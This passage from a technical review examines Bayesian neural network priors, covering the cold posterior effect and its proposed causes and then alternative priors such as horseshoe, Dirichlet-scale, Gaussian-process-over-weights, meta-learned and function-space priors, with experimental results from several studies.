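The cold posterior effect is the gap in predictive performance between T = 1 and the best temperature, so a prior can close it by improving predictions at T = 1 or by worsening them at the best temperature. Heavy-tailed priors improved predictions at T = 1 in the fully connected networks, which is good evidence that the Gaussian prior was harming predictions there. In the convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors removed the effect mostly by worsening the predictions of cooled posteriors, so a smaller cold posterior effect is not a reliable sign of a better prior.

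In the fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST, and helped little or not at all on small regression datasets. Fortuin and colleagues concluded that a misspecified prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, but drew no firm conclusion for ResNets. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) cites their study as showing that the effect tends to vanish under heavy-tailed priors. That summary fits the fully connected networks but omits the loss of performance in the convolutional ones.

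### Data augmentation

Engineers who train image classifiers usually flip and shift each image at random every time the network processes it. This practice, data augmentation, was part of Wenzel and colleagues' set-up for CIFAR-10. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the same code with and without it, using two methods of normalising the signals inside the network:

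| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior improved predictions with data augmentation and worsened them without it. Fortuin and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of cooling nearly disappeared in their ResNet when they turned augmentation off.

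One explanation is that the flipped and shifted copies provide extra evidence that the likelihood leaves out, so the posterior should be sharper than the original images alone would make it. It is unclear how much sharper, because several versions of one image are not independent observations. Cheng and colleagues cite 2022 work by Seth Nabarro and others in which the effect persisted under a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

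The best result in the table still comes from a cold posterior with augmentation. Switching augmentation off removes the cold posterior effect but lowers accuracy by about four points, and Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, object that practitioners cannot simply do without augmentation.

Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the cross-entropy was the same. The accuracy gap is about a fifth of the gap with augmentation. They described the result as slightly inconclusive but concluded that the effect remained, while Izmailov and colleagues cite it as evidence that T = 1 is near-optimal.

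### Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues then removed most of the doubt about inference by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with full-dataset gradients on 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. With a Gaussian prior of variance 0.2, no augmentation and T = 1, the sampled networks reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. On IMDB, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any other temperature they tested.

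Wenzel and colleagues found a cold posterior effect in their IMDB text model, which was trained without data augmentation. Noci and colleagues concluded from this that augmentation is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. However, when Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, well above the 81% originally reported. This weakens the text model as evidence that the effect has a cause other than augmentation.

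The choice of prior made little difference in these runs. A wide range of Gaussian prior variances gave similar results, all better than ordinary training. Very small variances hurt performance. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails, and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians. Each figure comes from a single chain of 80 samples, so the order of the three is uncertain.

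The Bayesian average did much worse on corrupted images. Its accuracy fell to 70.9% on CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage, compared with 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 71.0% for a single network. In a smaller experiment on MNIST with strong noise, a single posterior sample was about 20% accurate, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinarily trained network. Cooling to T = 0.001 closed this gap.

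The default prior may contribute to this failure. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always zero in training, so the data don't constrain their weights, and those weights follow the prior in posterior samples. Suppose a unit receives 100 such pixels through weights of variance 0.01. Test noise with standard deviation 3 on each pixel then adds noise with standard deviation 3 to the unit's sum. Weight decay would have set these weights to zero, so the noise would have no effect. Izmailov and colleagues instead suggest that each sample fits the data less well than a trained network, and that averaging makes up for this only on clean images. Changing the scale of the prior did not close the gap at T = 1.

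### Curated datasets

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that the likelihood is mainly at fault. The makers of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous images. In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose class y is

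p(y | x, w)^S

This is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, just as if the modeller had cooled it to a temperature of 1/S.

Wilson and Izmailov had earlier proposed treating a cold posterior as an ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power 1/T. Wenzel and colleagues objected that the class probabilities then no longer add up to 1, and that correcting this changes the posterior. At T = 1/3, for example, probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog become 0.729 and 0.001, which leaves 0.27 unassigned. They could assign this remainder only to an event that never happens, which they considered un-Bayesian. In Aitchison's model, the 0.27 is the probability that three labellers disagree and the image is left out. The standard cold posterior still doesn't account for the omitted images, so the match is approximate.

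Aitchison tested the theory on galaxy images from the Galaxy Zoo project, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the images the volunteers agreed on most, but by only about 20% on a random selection. Another test used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people. Training on one label per image gave a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all 50 gave a much weaker one. But using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times as strong, and cooling also strengthens the likelihood, so this result fits any theory in which a single label has too little weight.

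Adding random errors to the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it. Aitchison takes this as evidence that the effect does not come from a bad prior, since label noise should not matter if it did. This inference is not secure, because a sharper posterior also fits the wrong labels more closely, which could hide a benefit from weakening a bad prior.

Aitchison also found a strong effect in MAP training with prior variances of 2 divided by the number of incoming units. Here, multiplying only the log-likelihood by ten gives the same weights as multiplying the prior variance by ten, so the result is equally compatible with a Gaussian prior that is too narrow.

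### Separating the causes

Noci and colleagues tested the explanations separately. They found no cold posterior effect on a real curated dataset, but they could produce one by artificially curating data more and more strongly.

Noci and colleagues tested the prior by training on random subsets of different sizes, with the same number of gradient steps for each. The log-likelihood is a sum over the examples, whereas the log prior enters only once, so a bad prior should harm predictions more when there are few examples. If curation caused the cold posterior effect, the best temperature should be the same at every size. The results strongly linked the effect to the prior. Noci and colleagues concluded that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, so they do not expect a simple fix.

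The effect can also occur when inference is exact. In 2020, Ben Adlam and others found it in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model overestimated the noise in the data.

### The defence of vague weight priors

Wilson and Izmailov argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a prior on the weights has no meaning apart from the architecture, because generalisation depends on the distribution over functions that the two produce together. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that a vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network still favours some functions over others because of the architecture. On this view, a broad Gaussian is a reasonable default.

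The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results support part of this defence. Izmailov and colleagues found only minor differences between the weight priors they compared and concluded that the architecture matters more than the prior. Their Gaussian priors also performed well at T = 1.

But the argument shows only that the induced distribution over functions matters, not that a Gaussian on the weights induces a good one. Although ResNet-20 is highly structured, networks drawn from its Gaussian prior still assigned nearly every image to the same few classes. The spatially correlated prior also improved ResNet-20's predictions on CIFAR-10, so the weight prior still mattered despite the convolutional structure.

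### Prior families under practical approximations

Most of this evidence comes from sampling methods that need more compute than most practitioners have. Cheng and colleagues also varied the prior when they compared seven methods that need less compute. They tested Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷.

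The choice of prior family barely mattered. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped at all temperatures, and the other measures showed the same pattern. The priors differed somewhat in a few cases, such as one of the repulsive methods on FashionMNIST, but the differences between inference methods were much larger.

The strength of the cold posterior effect also depended on the inference method. It was pronounced for the mean-field methods, which can overestimate predictive variance, and it varied for the Laplace approximation. Repulsive methods that keep the networks apart by their weights were relatively stable across temperatures, while those that use the outputs depended slightly on temperature. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, before putting effort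 into simple prior families.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Fortuin and colleagues, who also found little sensitivity to the prior when they used mean-field inference. Mean-field inference approximates each weight's posterior with a Gaussian whatever the prior, so a heavy-tailed prior can change the approximation's mean and variance but cannot give it heavy tails. The approximation may therefore hide differences that accurate sampling would reveal.

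Cheng and colleagues state that their results do not show priors are unimportant. They fixed the scale and other settings of each prior in advance and tested only simple priors with independent weights. Their tuning budget was small, and they selected training settings by validation accuracy, which may have worsened the results on measures of uncertainty.

### Deep Q-learning

The cold posterior effect also occurs outside supervised learning. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action an agent could take. A Bayesian version uses a posterior over these networks to decide when to explore. The researchers sampled one network at a time and let the agent act on its estimates.

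Lower temperatures led to higher rewards in simplified Atari games, even in the game the researchers had used to tune their settings at T = 1. This is surprising because a posterior that is too narrow should make an agent explore too little.

They then pooled the trained weights of a hidden layer over 18 simulated environments, which is closer to the average-posterior test than using weights from a single dataset. The pooled weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them much better. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation improved the agent's rewards at T = 1 without retuning. A separate prior for each layer, learned from other environments, improved them further and nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and MAP training in three of the games. Neither change had much effect on MAP training.

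The likelihood was wrong as well. Deep Q-learning trains on the difference between the network's current estimate and an updated one based on the next reward, and the usual likelihood assumes that these errors are Gaussian. A statistical test rejected this assumption in every environment. Van der Vaart and colleagues then learned the error distribution from trained agents. This more realistic likelihood removed the cold posterior effect, as T = 1 beat MAP training in all but one game, where the agent learned nothing. But rewards were much lower than with the Gaussian likelihood, probably because the learned distribution was difficult to optimise.

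### What the alternative priors change

Most of these comparisons replace the Gaussian with a prior that has the same two properties, a single peak and independent weights.

| Study | Alternative to the default prior | Peaks | Dependence between weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues | Gaussians with other variances | One | None |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Logistic; mixture of two Gaussians | One | None |
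| Fortuin and colleagues | Laplace; Student-t | One | None |
| Fortuin and colleagues | Spatially correlated Gaussian | One | Within each filter |
| Cheng and colleagues | Laplace; Student-t; Cauchy | One | None |
| van der Vaart and colleagues | Laplace | One | None |
| van der Vaart and colleagues | Learned density for each layer | Not fixed in advance | None |

The mixture that Izmailov and colleagues tested has only one peak, because both of its components are centred at zero. The spatially correlated Gaussian is the only alternative with dependent weights, and it leaves different filters and different layers independent. These studies therefore show that the tails of the prior can matter and that correlations inside filters can help. They do not test a prior designed to have several separate peaks, or one with dependence between layers.

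Even the evidence for heavy tails may partly reflect dependence between weights. Suppose that the weights of each unit are Gaussian, with variance 0.2 in half of the units and 1.8 in the other half. Across the whole layer, the fourth moment would be 4.9 times the squared variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so a histogram of the weights would look heavy-tailed. A prior with a random variance for each unit would describe these weights better than an independent Laplace prior. Both kinds of prior can produce the same histogram, so the distribution of individual weights cannot distinguish them.

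## Priors that drop one peak or independence

Researchers have also built priors that give up the single peak, the independence of the weights, or both. They differ in where they put their peaks and which weights they link:

| Prior | Peaks | Dependence between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random scales shared by groups of weights | One, at zero | Within each group |
| Gaussian process over the weights | One, at zero | Within and across layers |
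| Points at separately trained networks | One per network | Across the whole network |
| Gaussian learned from many datasets | One, away from zero | Among the weights entering a unit |
| Mixture of Gaussians learned from many datasets | Up to one per component | Across the whole network |
| Default prior restricted to one ordering of the units | One | Between units |

Priors placed directly on functions make no explicit assumption about either property.

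### Random scales shared by groups of weights

The layer whose variance depends on a coin toss has a simple hierarchical prior. In general, each weight in such a prior is Gaussian with mean zero given its scale, and the scales are random. These priors all have one peak, at zero, because the Gaussian density falls along every straight line away from zero whatever the scales are, and an average of such densities falls too.

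The best-known example is the horseshoe prior, which gives weight k the variance τ²λₖ². The scale τ is common to the whole layer and λₖ belongs to one weight. Both have half-Cauchy distributions (the positive half of a Cauchy), so very large and very small values are common. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, the posterior mean of a weight is its least-squares estimate multiplied by 1 − κ, where

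κ = 1 / (1 + z²λ²)

and z grows with τ and the amount of data. If λ is fixed at 1, as in a Gaussian prior, then at z = 1 every estimate shrinks by half. Under the horseshoe, κ is below 0.1 in 20% of prior draws and above 0.9 in another 20%. The prior therefore expects some weights to survive almost intact and others to vanish.

Other versions give one scale to all the weights entering or leaving a unit, so that they shrink together. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* combines the two ideas. The weight from input k to unit j has variance τ²λⱼ²ξⱼₖ, where λⱼ² scales the total variance of the weights entering the unit and the shares ξⱼₖ, which are positive and add up to 1, divide that variance among them. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter α, and a small α gives most of the variance to a few weights.

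The study derives how this links the variances of two weights that enter the same unit. With p inputs, the two variances have positive covariance if the variance of λⱼ² divided by its squared mean exceeds 1/(pα), and negative covariance if the ratio is smaller. For example, with ten inputs and a coin toss that sets λⱼ² to 0.2 or 1.8, the ratio is 0.64. If α = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so a large variance for one weight makes large variances for the others more likely. If α = 0.1, the threshold is 1, so a large variance for one weight makes small ones for the others more likely, because it uses up much of the budget. The weights themselves are uncorrelated in both cases.

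The researchers compared four priors in networks with one hidden layer of 16 tanh units. Two were Dirichlet versions, one with a half-Cauchy distribution for λⱼ and the other with a half-Student-t. The Friedman data come from a formula in which only five of the ten inputs affect the output, and the Abalone task is to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data.

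| Prior | Friedman, 100 examples | Friedman, 500 examples | Abalone, 10% of the training data | Abalone, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.15 | 2.92 | 1.99 |
| Horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.11 | 2.58 | 1.95 |
| Dirichlet, half-Cauchy | 2.36 | 1.11 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| Dirichlet, half-Student-t | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.70 | 1.96 |

The Gaussian prior was clearly worse than the alternatives with little data, but the gap almost closed with more. On a breast cancer dataset, the alternatives were 96.5% accurate and the Gaussian was 93.9% accurate. With 114 test cases, that is a difference of three patients, and the Gaussian had the lowest calibration error.

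Dependence explains little of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the Dirichlet shares with independent ones, which removes the competition within a unit, the predictions were almost identical. Competition mainly helped with pruning, the removal of small weights after training. On Abalone, the error of the half-Cauchy version stayed nearly constant until about 90% of the weights were gone, while the error of the Gaussian and horseshoe networks began to rise at 40–50%.

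This prior adds unknowns and makes sampling harder. The scales and shares add about 1,000 unknowns to the 1,000 weights in the first layer of the running example. Half-Cauchy scales also produce extreme values that slow the sampler, so the researchers put a soft upper limit on λⱼ. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo throughout and left networks much larger than 16 units to future work.

### Correlating weights through unit variables

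Shared scales link the sizes of weights but not their signs. Karaletsos, Dayan and Ghahramani (2018), in *Probabilistic Meta-Representations Of Neural Networks*, proposed a prior that links both. Each unit has a unit variable, a short list of random numbers that describes the unit and is separate from its activation. The weight between two units depends on both of their unit variables, and in this first version a small neural network computed it from them.

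Karaletsos and Bui (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, replaced the small network with a random function f drawn from a Gaussian process. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the variables of the units at either end, the weight is

wᵢⱼ = f(zᵢ, zⱼ) + noise

Weights whose units have similar variables therefore tend to have similar values. This prior has the form that Aldous and Hoover derived for exchangeable tables, with f as the random quantity that the whole table shares.

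Suppose each unit variable has two standard normal entries, the noise is zero, and the kernel of the Gaussian process is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two pairs of unit variables. Two weights that leave the same unit then have a correlation of 1/3, and a weight entering a hidden unit has a correlation of 1/8 with a weight leaving it. Two weights with no unit in common still have a correlation of 1/9, even in different layers, because the same function f produces all the weights. Given the unit variables, the weights are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so this prior also has its only peak at zero.

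The correlations alone did not help much in a test on a sine curve with 100 training points. Karaletsos and Bui therefore built an input-dependent version, in which a second kernel controls how the weights change with the network's input. A periodic kernel makes the weights repeat at regular intervals. The table gives the root mean squared error between the training points and beyond them.

| Model | Between the training points | Beyond them |
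|---|---|---|
| Independent weights, mean-field inference | 0.17 | 3.51 |
| Independent weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.12 | 4.34 |
| Correlated weights | 0.24 | 2.59 |
| Correlated, input-dependent weights, smooth kernel | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Correlated, input-dependent weights, periodic kernel | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary Gaussian process, periodic kernel | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The plain correlated prior did the worst of the six between the training points. The periodic version did very well beyond them, but its kernel already encoded the curve's repetition, and an ordinary Gaussian process with the same kernel did as well. The experiment is good evidence that input-dependent weights can bring such knowledge into a network, but weak evidence that dependence between weights is useful in itself.

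The example network has 21,100 weights but only 311 units, counting inputs and output, so its unit variables take 622 numbers at two per unit. Exact calculations with the full covariance matrix of the weights are feasible only up to a few thousand weights, so for larger networks Karaletsos and Bui treat the weights as independent given the unit variables and a small set of values of f. The weights remain somewhat correlated in the approximate posterior because the unit variables are uncertain.

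### Separated peaks and deep ensembles

A prior with several separated peaks can be a mixture of Gaussians with different centres. Bayes' rule updates each component as if it were the whole prior, then changes its share from ρₖ to a value proportional to ρₖ pₖ(D), where pₖ(D) is the average likelihood of the data D under component k. Fisher and Marzouk's 200,000 fixed first layers are the limiting case in which every component has zero width, so the data can change only the components' shares, not their locations.

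The difficulty is where to put the centres. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that deep ensembles already solve this by putting them at trained networks. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance, usually by maximising p(D). MacKay's method is a limited form because it infers only a few prior variances, whereas Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow the prior to be any distribution.

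Let L* be the highest likelihood that any weight setting reaches. For any prior π,

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) π(w) dw ≤ L*

because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The two sides are equal only if π puts all its probability on weight settings that reach L*, so these are the best priors by this criterion. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w | D) = L* π(w) / L* = π(w)

and the posterior is the same as the prior. If ordinary training finds M weight settings that reach L*, a prior with probability 1/M on each is one of the best. Its posterior also gives 1/M to each, so the exact Bayesian prediction is the plain average of the M networks, which is what a deep ensemble computes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues state the result for the variational bound, maximised jointly over the prior and the approximate posterior, and the conclusion is the same.

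The proof requires every member to reach the maximum of the likelihood, without weight decay. In practice, their losses differ slightly. With 50,000 training examples, a difference of 0.0002 in the average loss is 10 nats in the log-likelihood. Under that prior, the exact posterior would then give the better network about 22,000 times as much weight as the other, so an equal average no longer matches it.

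A more basic objection is that the prior is chosen using the data and equals its own posterior, so updating on the data again changes nothing. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. The proof also covers M = 1, so a single trained network with no uncertainty about its weights is exactly Bayesian in the same sense, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer five networks to one.

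In the two-weight network with y = 2, any distribution over weights that satisfy w₁w₂ = 2 is a best prior. All of these priors predict a slope of 2 with no uncertainty, even though the measurement is noisy. The theorem therefore describes ensembles in Bayesian terms but does not explain why their uncertainty estimates are good. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest that a flexible learned prior may suit neural networks better than a rigid one, but say the reason is unclear. They also cite Taiga Abe and others, who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble matches its uncertainty estimates.

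### Empirical Bayes on the last layer

In *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) then try to learn a prior that is less extreme than a set of points. They represent it with a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. The flow covers only the last layer, because a flow over all the weights of a large network would be too big. For larger classifiers, they train the whole network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and train the flow to produce last layers that fit the data well.

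The objective is the average log-likelihood over draws from the flow. It has no KL penalty because the prior and the posterior are again the same distribution. Villecroze and colleagues rely on the flow's invertibility to stop it from collapsing onto a single point. But an invertible map can still make a distribution extremely narrow, and no term in the objective favours a wider one, so how much uncertainty remains depends partly on the optimiser.

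They compared the method with others that need a similar amount of computation and with an ensemble of five networks. The detection score measures how well the model's uncertainty separates images like the training images from images of another dataset, CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | Detection, trained on CIFAR-10 | Detection, trained on SVHN |
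|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 92.8% | 0.05 | | |
| Dropout at prediction time | 92.3% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 92.8% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Learned prior, last layer | 92.9% | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 94.8% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The learned prior roughly matched methods that use similar compute but did not consistently beat them. The ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated, but took about five times as much compute to train. Villecroze and colleagues blame the simplifications they made to keep the computation manageable. Separate training runs also produce networks with different features, which a flow over the last layer cannot represent.

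### Gaussian priors learned from many datasets

Learning the prior from other datasets avoids the circularity, because the new dataset can still change it. Rochussen and Fortuin do this with a model they call the Bayesian neural network process. They assume a collection of related tasks, each with its own small dataset, and learn one weight prior shared by all the tasks.

The prior is still Gaussian. The weights entering unit d of layer l have a joint distribution

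N(μ_d⁽ˡ⁾, Σ_d⁽ˡ⁾)

with a learned mean and a learned covariance matrix. Weights that enter different units remain independent, as do different layers. The prior therefore has one peak, usually away from zero, and its only dependence is among the weights entering the same unit. Units no longer have the same distribution either, so the prior does not treat reordered copies of a network equally.

For the posterior, Rochussen and Fortuin adapt Ober and Aitchison's layer-by-layer regressions, but give every unit an artificial target yᵢ and a noise variance sᵢ² at each data point instead of at a few inducing points. If h holds the activations of the previous layer, with one row per data point, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the values 1/sᵢ², the posterior covariance S and mean m of the unit's incoming weights are

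S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + hᵀΛh,  m = S(Σ⁻¹μ + hᵀΛy)

An additional network for each layer produces the artificial targets from the data points. Once trained on many tasks, these networks give the approximate posterior for a new task without further optimisation.

Training splits each dataset into context points, which the model conditions on, and target points, which it predicts. The objective adds the log predictive density of the target points to the variational bound on the context points. Rochussen and Fortuin found that both terms were necessary. With the bound alone, priors trained on step and sawtooth functions still behaved like the default prior they started from. With the predictive term alone, training produced a poor model of the data or became numerically unstable.

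### What the learned priors can represent

Rochussen and Fortuin trained the model on several kinds of function, including sawtooth waves, step functions and synthetic heartbeat signals. Functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. In another experiment, each task was an MNIST image, treated as a function from pixel position to brightness. Many of the images drawn from the learned prior were recognisable digits. They judged both results by eye.

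A distribution over step functions or digits has many separate peaks, but the prior over the weights has only one. A single tanh unit shows how this is possible. Let its incoming weight be very close to 100, its outgoing weight very close to 1, and its bias b Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The output, tanh(100x + b), is a step from −1 to +1 at x = −b/100. At x = 0, it is within 0.04 of −1 or +1 in 98% of draws, so its distribution has two sharp peaks. The three parameters are independent and their joint prior has one peak. It differs from the default only in its means and variances.

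This weakens the claim that a prior needs several peaks in weight space to express a varied set of functions. Rochussen and Fortuin suggest that the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, on how closely mean-field Gaussian posteriors can match any predictive distribution, probably extends to priors. If so, a prior with independent weights could in principle express a varied set of functions too. Rochussen and Fortuin's experiments do not test this, because their priors have correlated weights within each unit.

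### Good priors do not replace good inference

Next, they compared six inference methods under the scaled default prior and the learned prior. The tasks were to predict three kinds of synthetic function and rainfall over part of Europe centred on Switzerland. In the rainfall test tasks, the models had no data from Switzerland, so their predictions there relied heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but large differences between the inference methods remained. They concluded that a good prior is not enough without good inference.

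The prior was learned with an objective that uses the model's own approximate posterior, so the comparison may favor that approximation over others, such as mean-field inference. The result is still evidence that the right prior doesn't make every inference method good enough.

Learned priors can also overfit when there are few tasks. Rochussen and Fortuin split the Abalone data by sex, trained on the male and female shellfish, and tested on the infants, so they had only two training tasks. They had ten in a second problem, which used gene-expression data from single cells. They learned the prior for some of the weights, starting with the early layers, and kept the default for the rest. Learning 80% of the prior worked best for Abalone, where the fully learned prior overfitted, and 50% worked best for the cells. These percentages are rough because each problem had only one test task, but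 a partly learned prior did better than a fully learned or fully default one.

The learned covariances require a lot of memory and computation. The example network has 21,100 weights, and their means and covariances take about 1.04 million numbers to store. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the computation needed for inference by about 16. Rochussen and Fortuin also derive the calculations for priors that correlate all the weights of a layer, where doubling the width multiplies the computation by 64. A Gaussian that correlated all the network's weights across all layers would need a covariance matrix with about 223 million separate entries. The method also requires a collection of related datasets, and Rochussen and Fortuin regard the problem as unsolved for a modeller with only one.

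### The rival proposal: a mixture

In *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2022), Park, Almecija and colleagues also learn a prior from many tasks, but theirs can have several Gaussian components. They replace the network with its linear approximation around a learned weight setting, as in linearised Laplace. A Gaussian prior on the weights then gives a Gaussian process, and the posterior has an exact formula. When the tasks fall into distinct groups, they use an equal mixture with one Gaussian per group. For a new task, the method picks the component that gives the data the highest likelihood and updates only that one. The method appeared at a conference in 2026.

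They tested the mixture on tasks that were either sine curves or straight lines. With five data points per task, its mean squared error was 0.0024, against 0.125 for the best competing method in the table. It also recognised quadratic curves as unfamiliar almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.994. Two competitors that had detected unfamiliar tasks well in a single-group test scored only about 0.5 here. A version with one Gaussian also beat the two main baselines, but the mixture beat them by more.

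Rochussen and Fortuin say their results suggest that a mixture is unnecessary, though they did not compare the two methods directly. Both positions can be correct, because the mixture makes up for the linear approximation. In a linearised network, the output is a linear function of the weights, so a Gaussian prior on the weights always gives a Gaussian distribution over functions, with one peak. Getting several groups of functions therefore requires several components. In the full network, the nonlinear layers can produce the groups from a single Gaussian, as in the tanh example. The evidence for the mixture is limited to synthetic curves, because Park and colleagues' image experiment had only one group of tasks.

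The linear approximation takes much less computation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, because each component's covariance is limited to a few directions, those to which the network's output is most sensitive on the training tasks. The method currently handles regression with Gaussian noise but not classification.

### Removing the symmetric copies

A prior can reduce the number of peaks in the posterior by excluding equivalent copies of each network. In the two-weight network, we can require w₁ > 0 and double the prior density there. The posterior then has one peak, at (1.32, 1.32), and every prediction stays the same, because each excluded network has an equivalent in the allowed region with the same density under the original prior. For hidden units, the corresponding constraint is to order them, for example by the size of their biases. This makes the units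 dependent, since knowing one bias limits the others, but leaves the distribution over functions unchanged. The boundary of the allowed region can cut through the posterior where two units have similar biases, which may create new difficulties for a sampler.

Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested a more elaborate constraint. They split a layer's square weight matrix W into a symmetric part, (W + Wᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part must be positive definite, and the antisymmetric part must satisfy a sign condition. For a 2 × 2 matrix, positive definite means that both diagonal entries of W are positive and their product exceeds the square of the average of the other two entries.

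Their network had two inputs, two hidden units and nine parameters, and learned to separate two classes in a noisy pattern of four clusters. They computed the posterior with nested sampling, a method designed to find separate peaks and measure the probability in each. The posterior had 14 prominent peaks with a uniform prior on the weights and two with the constraint, and the predictions were equivalent.

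The two remaining peaks corresponded to different functions, one that fitted the training data better and one that did better on test data. Their Bayesian average gave a class boundary that no single network of that size could produce.

The constraint somewhat reduces the layer's flexibility, although Yallup and colleagues describe it as keeping all of it. If the two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), no reordering or change of signs satisfies the condition, so the constraint excludes this network and all its copies. It removes layers whose units respond to nearly the same direction, which did no visible harm in their example. The constraint also applies only to square weight matrices, and nested sampling is limited to roughly 1,000 parameters.

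### Priors on functions

The remaining alternative is to specify a prior over functions instead of setting one for the weights directly. Some methods adjust the weight prior until networks drawn from it resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. Others replace the variational penalty on the weights with a penalty on the functions. Still others, such as the method of Cinquin and colleagues, build a Laplace approximation from a function-space prior. The modeller can choose how smooth or periodic the function should be, without deciding how many peaks the weight prior should have or which weights should depend on one another.

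Rochussen and Fortuin object that the chosen prior is nearly always a Gaussian process, which turns Bayesian deep learning into approximate Gaussian process inference. The network then loses learned features, a problem for which researchers also criticise very wide networks under the default prior. Karaletsos and Bui raise a related point about a method of this type by Sun and others (2019). They say it needs a complicated training scheme to make the network match the Gaussian process, and in the limit it reproduces that process. In Karaletsos and Bui's own prior, the kernel only guides the weights, and the posterior can reduce its influence if the kernel fits the data poorly.

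A Gaussian process also restricts the functions themselves, because the joint density of its values has only one peak. If a step function is equally likely to be −1 or +1 at some input, the Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 8% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, on values the function never takes. This restriction comes from choosing a Gaussian process, and other priors over functions can avoid it. For example, the priors that Rochussen and Fortuin learned include step functions.
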